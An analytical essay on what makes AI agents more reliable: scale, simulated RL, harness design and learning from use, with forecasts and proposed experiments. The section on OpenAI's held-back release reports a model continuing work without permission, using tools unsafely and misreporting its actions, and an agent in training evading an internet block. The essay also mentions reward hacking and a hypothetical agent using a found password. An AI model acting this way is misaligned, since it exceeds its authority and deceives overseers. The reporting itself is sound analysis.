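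Jackson and colleagues suggest that an agent working alone for hours will get feedback from its user less often, but that the feedback should be clearer, which partly compensates, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Whether the added clarity is enough depends on how many decisions each judgment covers. In the earlier calculation of how much an agent can learn from a late outcome, ten times as many decisions required ten times as many attempts, so the feedback would have to become much clearer to make up for a long task.

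### What made Composer good in the first place

Live training began with a model that people already wanted to use. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built the next version from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor continued pretraining it, mostly on code, and then trained it by RL on simulated coding sessions. The table gives scores in percent, all from Cursor's own harness.

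| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, and Cursor credits the further pretraining and the simulated RL. The improvement on public tests is less certain. Kimi's developer reports that K2.5 scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, which would leave Composer 2 less than a point ahead. One would expect specialised training to produce a large gain on Cursor's own kind of work and a smaller one elsewhere.

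These 25 points can't be compared directly with a 2.28% rise in edits kept, because one is a test score and the other describes customers' behaviour. But Cassano says live RL can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it any feedback.

Live training is also inefficient at present. In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same request 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real user provides one attempt. Failures in the product also annoy customers, while those in simulation only waste some computing time. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the training infrastructure, calls live training the "cherry on top". Cassano hopes it will play a larger part in the future.

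Cursor also ran a small experiment in which it gave three copies of a Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights different amounts of further pretraining, followed by identical RL. The more the pretraining reduced a copy's loss, the higher its reward after RL. This is good evidence for the moderate case for scale, in which pretraining and RL reinforce each other. The model's size stayed the same, so the gains came from more data and computing power.

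Composer 2 also learned in simulation to summarise long sessions. RL gives the summaries the same final reward as the rest of the work, so a summary that loses something important is penalised if the task then fails. Cassano says that Composer can take in 200,000 tokens at once but works through millions during training by summarising as it goes. Patel had complained that Claude Code lost the reasons for its changes when it condensed a session, and Cursor's method addresses that weakness without needing customers.

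Even so, customers probably helped Cursor build Composer, though the scores can't isolate their contribution. Sequoia's Sonya Huang suggested to Cassano that Cursor's position gave it unusual access to coding data for the further pretraining, and he agreed. Cursor also chose simulated tasks that matched the most common uses of its product. According to AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, users of an early prototype called "cheetah" loved its speed but didn't find it clever enough for everyday work. Cursor then worked to make it more capable, aiming for a version its own programmers would choose to use every day.

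But Cursor didn't depend on its customers for practice environments. Cassano points out that GitHub has a huge supply of working code that anyone can turn into training tasks.

To build a stronger model than Composer 2, Cursor kept the same Kimi base but trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It also gave the model written hints when it used a tool wrongly. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at 67 and Codex with GPT-5.5 at 65. For some of the synthetic tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's existing tests as the grader. Cursor says that producing tasks on this scale led to unexpected reward hacking, so synthetic tasks don't remove that problem, which live training also had.

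A company with a great many real sessions still simulated most of its model's extra practice, which suggests that simulation was the cheaper way to improve the model at that stage. That choice is weaker evidence about work whose results come late, such as February's estimate, which no test can check when it is made.

### Longer runs and more experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

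The line rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each release if better models had caused the rise. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, while the product was also improving. It concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them.

The smooth line is only moderate evidence for this. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden jump, and people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. A better model can also shorten turns by working faster. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic thinks the decline may be due to the new users and to people returning from holiday projects to ordinary work. If new users can shorten the longest turns, a different change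 in who uses the tool could have helped lengthen them.

Anthropic also compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. Some of the difference may arise because people whose agents keep failing are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

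Anthropic's data on its own staff's use of Claude Code is a closer measure of reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Anthropic's models, its product and its employees' skill all changed in those months, so the result fits every explanation in this dispute.

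It also shows how commercial use could make agents seem more reliable without changing them. Suppose an accounts agent gets 95% of invoice matches right but only half of its estimates. A manager who gives it equal numbers of both will see it succeed 72.5% of the time. If she learns to give it nine matches for every estimate, she will see 90.5%. The rate rises because the manager has learned which tasks to assign, while the agent's weights are unchanged and its notes may be too.

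Usage figures are a poor guide to what an agent can do in general, because people hand over the tasks they expect to go well. The figures can also understate a better model's ability if users give it harder work, as may have happened at OpenAI.

People have since had much more practice with these tools. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 found that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, which gives users plenty of time to learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

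Most of this evidence comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from customers who build their own products on its models, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Programmers can test an agent's work before anyone relies on it. Anthropic notes that checking work in finance, law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it, so trust in agents could grow more slowly there.

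A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions in that sample, though Anthropic found that its method tends to overestimate this. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, and Anthropic counts emailing a customer as irreversible. Closing half a year of accounts would involve many irreversible actions, such as sending reports to managers and making payments.

### How companies get reliable work from unreliable agents

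Companies mostly handle agents' unreliability by giving them less to do alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that have agents in use and a survey of the builders of 86 other agent systems, all either in full use or in a pilot with real users. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47%, fewer than five. People check the agent's output in 74%.

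Frequent checks keep errors from accumulating, because a person can correct mistakes before the agent takes its next few steps. A company with enough people to check the work can therefore use an agent to run a long process that the agent couldn't complete alone.

One of the teams uses an agent to prepare requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the plan. Another team lets its agent investigate faults in running software but doesn't let it change anything, so it can only write a report for an engineer. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed their agent's sequence of tasks in advance.

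Fourteen of the 20 teams use models as the developer supplies them, without further training. Five fine-tune a model on examples, at least for some clients, and only one uses a model trained with RL. Two teams said existing models were already good enough. Others said that training takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the developer releases a new version.

Supporters of learning from use tend to overlook this practical obstacle. A company that has spent six months teaching its agent to estimate contractors' bills will lose those lessons if it switches to a better model, unless they are in notes or examples that the new model can use. The faster general models improve, the less such training is worth. Patel expects a model that has learned a company's work to be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, but for now the companies in this study prefer to be able to switch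 models.

However, new models cause trouble even without training. Companies adjust their instructions and checks to suit one model's behavior, and these can stop working with a more capable successor. One team kept running old models alongside new ones for this reason. This weakens a simple version of the case for scale, in which customers only have to wait for the next release.

Privacy also limits how much models can learn from use. Among the surveyed systems, 69% handle confidential data, and the team that runs the insurance agent has contracts that stop the model's developer from training on patients' records. An accounting firm would probably want the same. Patel thinks developers will offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, but some customers aren't free to accept.

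The insurance team also learns of the agent's mistakes late, when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Pan and colleagues found that programming was a rare exception, because software can check code quickly.

How soon benefits appear may affect which agents companies build. In the survey, 80% of respondents gave higher productivity as a reason for building an agent, and only 12% gave lower risk. A company can measure saved hours within weeks, but may need years to show that an agent has prevented losses. Customer demand therefore favours agents whose benefits appear early, which counts against the view that commerce will reward learning from late results.

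Cautious use also limits the data that developers could learn from. If a person intervenes after every ten steps, developers can't see what the agent would have done over the next thousand. But each correction arrives quickly and concerns a specific mistake, which makes it much easier to learn from than a bad result months later. Agents could learn a lot about short stretches of work from the deployed systems in the study, but very little about running unsupervised for months.

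Pan and colleagues conclude that companies achieve reliability through the design of the whole system, not through better models or training methods. Their study can't quite show this, because it includes only agents that reached real users, and failed projects may have limited their agents just as tightly. The sample is also small and partly drawn from the researchers' professional networks. The figures on steps come from 60 systems, and those on human checking from only 31. The data date from April to November 2025, and the most capable agents have improved a great deal since then. The study is still good evidence of what companies were willing to rely on, but weaker evidence of what agents could do.

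### An agent that ran a shop

In 2025 Anthropic gave an agent more freedom than most of those companies would. In Project Vend, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose products, set prices and answered customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It could search the web and keep notes, but nothing in its harness prevented it from selling at a loss.

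The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Its discounts are more relevant to whether it learned from feedback. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for a staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

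Andon Labs had seen similar lapses in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so a longer context would probably not have prevented them.

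The real shop did much better in a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. People added this requirement to the harness because of failures in the shop's first month. Because there was only one shop and several things changed at once, nobody can say how much the newer models contributed.

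### A release that OpenAI held back

Persistent agents can also fail in a different way, by continuing to work but doing things nobody authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, in internal tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission. It also used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave false accounts of what it had done.

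Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She also said it had improved in that it was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. OpenAI therefore had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

This complicates the idea that the market will reward agents for staying on task. If a contractor's bill is missing when the May accounts are due, an agent that gives up easily might leave the entry blank, while a very persistent one might find a password in an old email and log in to the contractor's billing system. Both are unreliable, but a company that measured only how many months of accounts each agent closed would prefer the second.

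A model's restraint in one test may also be a poor predictor of its restraint in another. When OpenAI launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through the software that other organisations rely on.

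OpenAI had another failure on September 20 of that year, when an agent in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run went on for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after the company barred internet access and used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

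On November 17, seven weeks after news of the cancelled release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claims that the model does complex professional work more efficiently and follows users' directions more closely when making documents and spreadsheets. Bloomberg gives no results from the tests that had held back GPT-6.1. Following directions about a spreadsheet's layout is also much easier than stopping to ask before using someone else's password.

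Commercial pressure gave OpenAI reasons both for and against caution. It wants to sell agents to businesses, which have good reason to refuse one that exceeds its authority, but it was also competing with Anthropic, whose shares were days from their stock-market debut when GPT-6.2 came out. OpenAI chose the tests, decided what counted as passing and selected the results to publish. It also found the fault in GPT-6.1 before release, without a customer having to encounter it first.

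## Forecasts and tests that would separate the explanations

Several people in this dispute have made dated forecasts. Such forecasts can help settle it if the rival explanations imply different dates, but most of the published ones could come true for more than one reason.

### Taxes by 2028, learning on the job by 2032

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds to two forecasts. The first was that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. The second was that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would know his audience and his preferences as well as a human editor would.

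Patel's 2028 date doesn't depend on AI learning from use. He thought AI's ability to use computers in 2025 was about where its language ability had been with GPT-2, and OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His 2032 date requires a new method, because he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. He also thought that developers could not keep increasing training compute more than fourfold a year beyond 2030, and that progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms.

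Kokotajlo replied that he roughly agreed about the taxes but gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expects automated programmers to speed up AI research so much that an idea that might otherwise take until 2032 would arrive within months. They therefore disagree more about how fast research will go than about whether agents need to learn on the job.

In December 2025, Patel still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* covers several later updates towards shorter timelines, including one Patel made in November 2026. The dates of 2028 and 2032 are therefore best read as his view in 2025.

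Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, made a bolder forecast when they told Patel to expect an agent that could do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. That deadline is close, and the forecast looks likely to fail if the agent must be anywhere near as reliable as a taxpayer would want. Models were still very inconsistent at ordinary bookkeeping in the 2026 APEX-Accounting tests.

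### Forecasts of time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters) and the general public, conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 6 minutes above the public's median forecast and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

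The same people forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These dates may also prove too late, since METR's November measurements reportedly put the newest models at about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still about 0.19 times as long, the 80% horizon would already be 7.6 hours. However, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes on tasks that OpenAI's researchers assign, so the measured horizon could depend more on which tasks are used than on the year.

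Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also forecast too little progress. In January 2026 she expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by December, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone didn't show that her forecast was wrong. A horizon of 40 hours in November would be at the upper end of her range.

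Forecasts in words are harder to score. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she explains that she thought the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous when she looked again. People could argue for much longer about Patel's forecast for 2032, that AI will learn as "organically" as a person.

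None of these horizon forecasts depends on a particular way of training agents. An eight-hour horizon in 2028 could result from larger models, more RL, customers' data, or a combination of these.

### The automated coder and the automated researcher

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's horizons had grown faster than they expected. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

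By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a different measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it would arrive around the end of 2027.

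In their full model, capability depends on "effective compute", which combines computing power and better training methods. The model does not treat data separately, but assumes that it improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modeling data separately would make the forecast date slightly later. The arrival of an automated coder in 2028 would therefore not be evidence that scale was enough without customers' data.

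In another of its methods, the group predicts when the automated coder will arrive from AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The group treats revenue as a result of capability. Supporters of commercial use think revenue also increases capability, because it pays for training and affects what companies train models to do. A curve relating revenue to capability will fit equally well whichever caused the other.

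The group's forecast changed again after METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from the report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the fastest of their models had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

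Zvi puts the chance of this somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. The revision depends heavily on one report about one company, and the forecast is very sensitive to how fast the acceleration grows.

In September 2026, OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it gave no probability of meeting that target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much progress is still needed. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

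On the longer tasks, the odds of success rose about 3.6-fold in those seven months. At that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. That would be a large improvement, but a researcher also has to choose what to work on and carry a project through for months. OpenAI could reach its target with any mixture of larger models, more RL and better harnesses. Its researchers' daily use of agents could also supply training data.

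### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations differ more clearly in the pattern of improvement they predict than in when they predict it. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main reason agents became more reliable.

| Observation | Larger pretraining | More RL on simulated tasks | Changed design | Learning from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with frozen weights | Strong from the first day | Strong from the first day on work that resembles the practice | Improves when the harness does; a new architecture may need its weights to change | Weak on long jobs unless memory can grow |
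| Improvement between releases | None | None | Only when the developer changes the harness, or if the architecture stores lessons | Steady, and faster with more use |
| Transfer to fields without users | Broad | Good if the practice taught general habits, otherwise patchy | Good where the same checks and notes apply | Weak |
| Gains from size at fixed later training | Large | Small | Small | Small, unless larger models learn faster from use |
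| Gap between 50% and 80% horizons | Both horizons lengthen and their ratio stays about the same | Narrows on practised tasks | Narrows if checks catch occasional errors | Narrows at companies where the agent has worked longest |

A test with frozen weights can show whether an agent has to keep learning after release, but not where the model's earlier skills came from. For example, a developer might train a model on last year's customer sessions, freeze the weights and release it. The model would perform well from its first day at a new company, even though it had learned from commercial use.

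Transfer is also hard to test fairly, because the fields with the most users tend to be those where people can check the results. According to Newsroom America, the central question about METR's November results is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR looks like a failure of transfer, but the reason could be either that such designs are hard to grade or that customers rarely ask for them. A cleaner test would use work that software can grade but nobody yet pays for, such as keeping accounts under an invented set of rules.

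The gap between the 50% and 90% horizons is probably the weakest of the five signs, because changing the mix of tasks can change it. An extreme gap would still be informative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts such a gap for the end of 2026, with a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

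If an agent had a 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and a 90% horizon of two working days (16 hours), the second would be 1/125 of the first, whereas a constant failure rate would make it about a seventh. A gap that large would mean that success depended mostly on something other than task length. RL on simulated tasks could produce this pattern, because developers can best simulate software tasks that are easy to check, but the pattern would not prove that RL caused it.

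### Why existing data rarely decide

The main difficulty is that developers improve everything at once. Suppose every release doubles the size of a model and the amount of RL. Each doubling of size raises some measure of reliability by *a*, and each doubling of RL raises it by *b*. Every release then brings a gain of

a + b

Ten releases would be enough to estimate the sum of *a* and *b* very precisely, but not either one alone, because the figures would look the same whether the whole gain came from size or from RL. More releases help only when a developer breaks the pattern of increasing both together, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. User data usually grows as well, because better models attract more customers, and developers also change the harness.

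Spending on experts also makes the explanations harder to separate. Patel's December 2025 essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that benchmark gains reflect both larger scale and billions of dollars paid to doctors and other specialists for questions and worked answers. Someone who sees only a bigger model and a better score might credit size for what the specialists contributed.

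Outsiders usually lack the figures needed to separate these causes, and even people with exceptional access have struggled. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff saw Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models. The staff estimated that about 80% of the company's acceleration came from using AI in research, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. They also thought the overall pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

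METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but told the public that "it's hard to say exactly how much". More openness would help, but it would not be enough if the company's own staff can't separate the causes.

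The 80% figure also doesn't show which of AI's contributions made the resulting agents better. AI can help researchers write better RL tasks, find faults in a harness or make pretraining more efficient.

Separating the explanations requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed. Cursor's A/B tests did this for a few hours of live training, but did not compare it with the same amount of extra practice in simulation. A developer or a well-funded group working with open models could run three larger experiments.

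### A ladder of model sizes

In the first experiment, researchers would train models that differ only in size, with perhaps 8, 32, 128 and 512 billion weights. They would pretrain each model on the same text, train it with RL on the same simulated tasks, and run it in the same harness. Before and after RL, they would measure how long a job each model could do and how consistently. Cursor ran a similar experiment with three copies of a Qwen model, but varied the amount of pretraining instead of size.

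"The same RL" could mean the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute. If every weight takes part in producing each token, an attempt by the largest model needs about 64 times as much compute as an attempt of the same length by the smallest. With equal compute, the largest model would therefore get about a 64th as many attempts. The researchers should run both comparisons, because a supporter of scale could object to one and a sceptic to the other.

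Researchers would also need tasks that every model sometimes completes. If only the largest model can finish a task, only that model can learn from it by RL. This is an advantage of size, but it depends on RL, so a model that had only been pretrained would not have it. Measuring the models before and after RL would show how much of the final difference existed before RL.

If larger pretraining is the main cause, the four models should differ widely before RL and keep most of that difference afterwards. If practice matters more, all four should improve greatly and end up closer together. Repeating the experiment with twice as much RL would show whether extra practice can make up for smaller size.

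Fithian found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty, so the researchers would have to compare gains carefully. If each increase in model size multiplied the horizon by less than the last, larger models might seem to bring diminishing returns even if the tasks had only become harder at a faster rate as they got longer.

### A staggered rollout

The second experiment would compare learning from use with its most serious rival, more practice in simulation. The developer would randomly divide 300 companies that use the same accounts agent into three groups. The first group's agents would begin learning from their real work in January, the second group's in July, and the third group's the following January. Until its start date, each group would use a version of the agent trained on simulated tasks with an equal amount of computing power.

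Random assignment keeps the groups comparable, and measuring them all in the same month keeps the effects of tax season from being mistaken for learning. Staggering the switch makes companies easier to recruit, because each eventually gets an agent that learns from its work. It also lets researchers repeat the comparison when the second group switches.

The steps can't be much shorter than the delay in the feedback. An agent that starts in January doesn't get a six-month result until the end of June, so the effect of learning from it would appear only in the second half of the year. The developer would also have to keep the same underlying model for the whole experiment while competitors released better ones, which is probably the biggest drawback.

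The groups' lessons must also stay separate. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system can learn separately for each user or pool what it learns in one central model. Pooling is an important part of the case for commercial use, so the developer could pool lessons within each group. But if it pooled them across groups, agents whose turn had not yet come would also learn from real work.

The researchers would give every agent the same test jobs so that managers' choice of jobs doesn't affect the results. These jobs would include cost estimates that can be checked against bills that arrive months later.

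Groups given equal computing power can still have different costs. Developers pay to build simulated tasks, while customers bear the losses from mistakes in real accounts. The researchers should report both costs. They could also add a group of agents that practise on simulated tasks built from other customers' records. If these agents did as well as those that learned from their own work, developers would need information about real work but could still do all the training before release.

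### Six months with frozen weights

In the third experiment, two copies of an agent would work from January to June with their weights and harness fixed. One would keep all its notes. The other would start each month with the current ledger and the original instructions, but none of its earlier notes. If the first copy came to perform better, the cause would be either its accumulated notes or chance.

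A third copy could receive notes of the same length from a different company, to show whether an agent learns general lessons about bookkeeping from the notes or only facts about one set of contractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, from a system's capabilities. An agent that has noted a contractor's $14,000 bill may estimate that contractor's next bill better without learning anything about estimating. The June test should therefore include contractors who don't appear in the notes.

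The researchers could run this for many companies, since one agent's half-year would be weak evidence. They could save time with a simulated clock like SCLATE's, but some copies of the agent should work at real companies, where people respond to what it does.

Both sides could claim a success, because the agent would have learned from real outcomes, as supporters of commercial use recommend, and through its context, as many defenders of scale expect. The researchers could then add copies of the agent whose weights change as well as their notes. If these copies did no better, developers would have little reason to solve forgetting. If they did much better on unfamiliar contractors, that would suggest training can store something useful that the notes did not contain.

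They should also run the experiment with a small and a large model. The large model might take better notes or learn more from the same notes. Either way, the benefit of use would depend on model size, making it much harder to separate the two effects.

### When there is no single cause

Suppose researchers test a small model and a large model, each in a frozen version and a version trained on six months of real use. The percentages below are invented and show the share of half-year accounts that each version completes correctly.

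| | Frozen | Trained on use | Gain from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Large model | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Gain from size | 15 points | 23 points | |

If the effects of size and use added, the large model trained on use would complete 40 + 15 + 12 = 67% of the accounts. It completes 75%. The extra 8 points are an interaction, a gain that appears only when both changes are present. Perhaps the large model learns why the contractor's bill exceeded the estimate, while the small one learns only to predict higher bills.

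The total improvement is 35 points. Making the small frozen model larger adds 15 points, and then training it on use adds another 20. In the reverse order, training on use adds 12 points and the larger size adds 23. Both ways of dividing the credit are correct. They differ because the two changes together add 8 points more than the sum of their separate gains, and those 8 points count toward whichever change comes second.

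Removing each change from the finished agent doesn't settle it either. The agent loses 23 points without its extra size and 20 without training on use. Those losses total 43 points, but the agent gained only 35. The total counts 8 points twice because the agent needs both changes to gain them.

Splitting the interaction equally would give size 19 points and use 16. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a bonus between two teams, but no experiment could show that an equal split is the true one. The question of which one caused the gain therefore has no single answer, even when every number is known exactly.

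How large an interaction is also depends on the scale used to measure it. Greater size cuts the frozen model's failure rate from 60% to 45%, a reduction of a quarter. Training on use cuts the small model's failure rate from 60% to 48%, a reduction of a fifth. If both reductions applied to the same model, the large model trained on use would fail 36% of the time and succeed 64%. The interaction would then be 11 points. Anyone claiming that size and use reinforce each other should specify the scale.

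Real percentages would also contain chance variation. To detect the 15-point gain from size at two standard errors, researchers would need about 87 half-year jobs for each of the two frozen models. To detect the 8-point interaction at the same threshold, they would need about 580 for each of the four versions, or more than 2,300 in all. These numbers assume that the jobs are independent, and even then each test would detect its effect only about half the time. A small experiment could easily show that size and use both help without showing whether they help more together.

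A developer can still ask what the next change would add to its current model. Starting from the small frozen model, greater size adds 15 points and training on use adds 12, so training on use would be the better buy if it cost half as much. A developer that already has the large model can gain another 20 points from training on use. Two companies could therefore agree on all the evidence and make opposite choices.
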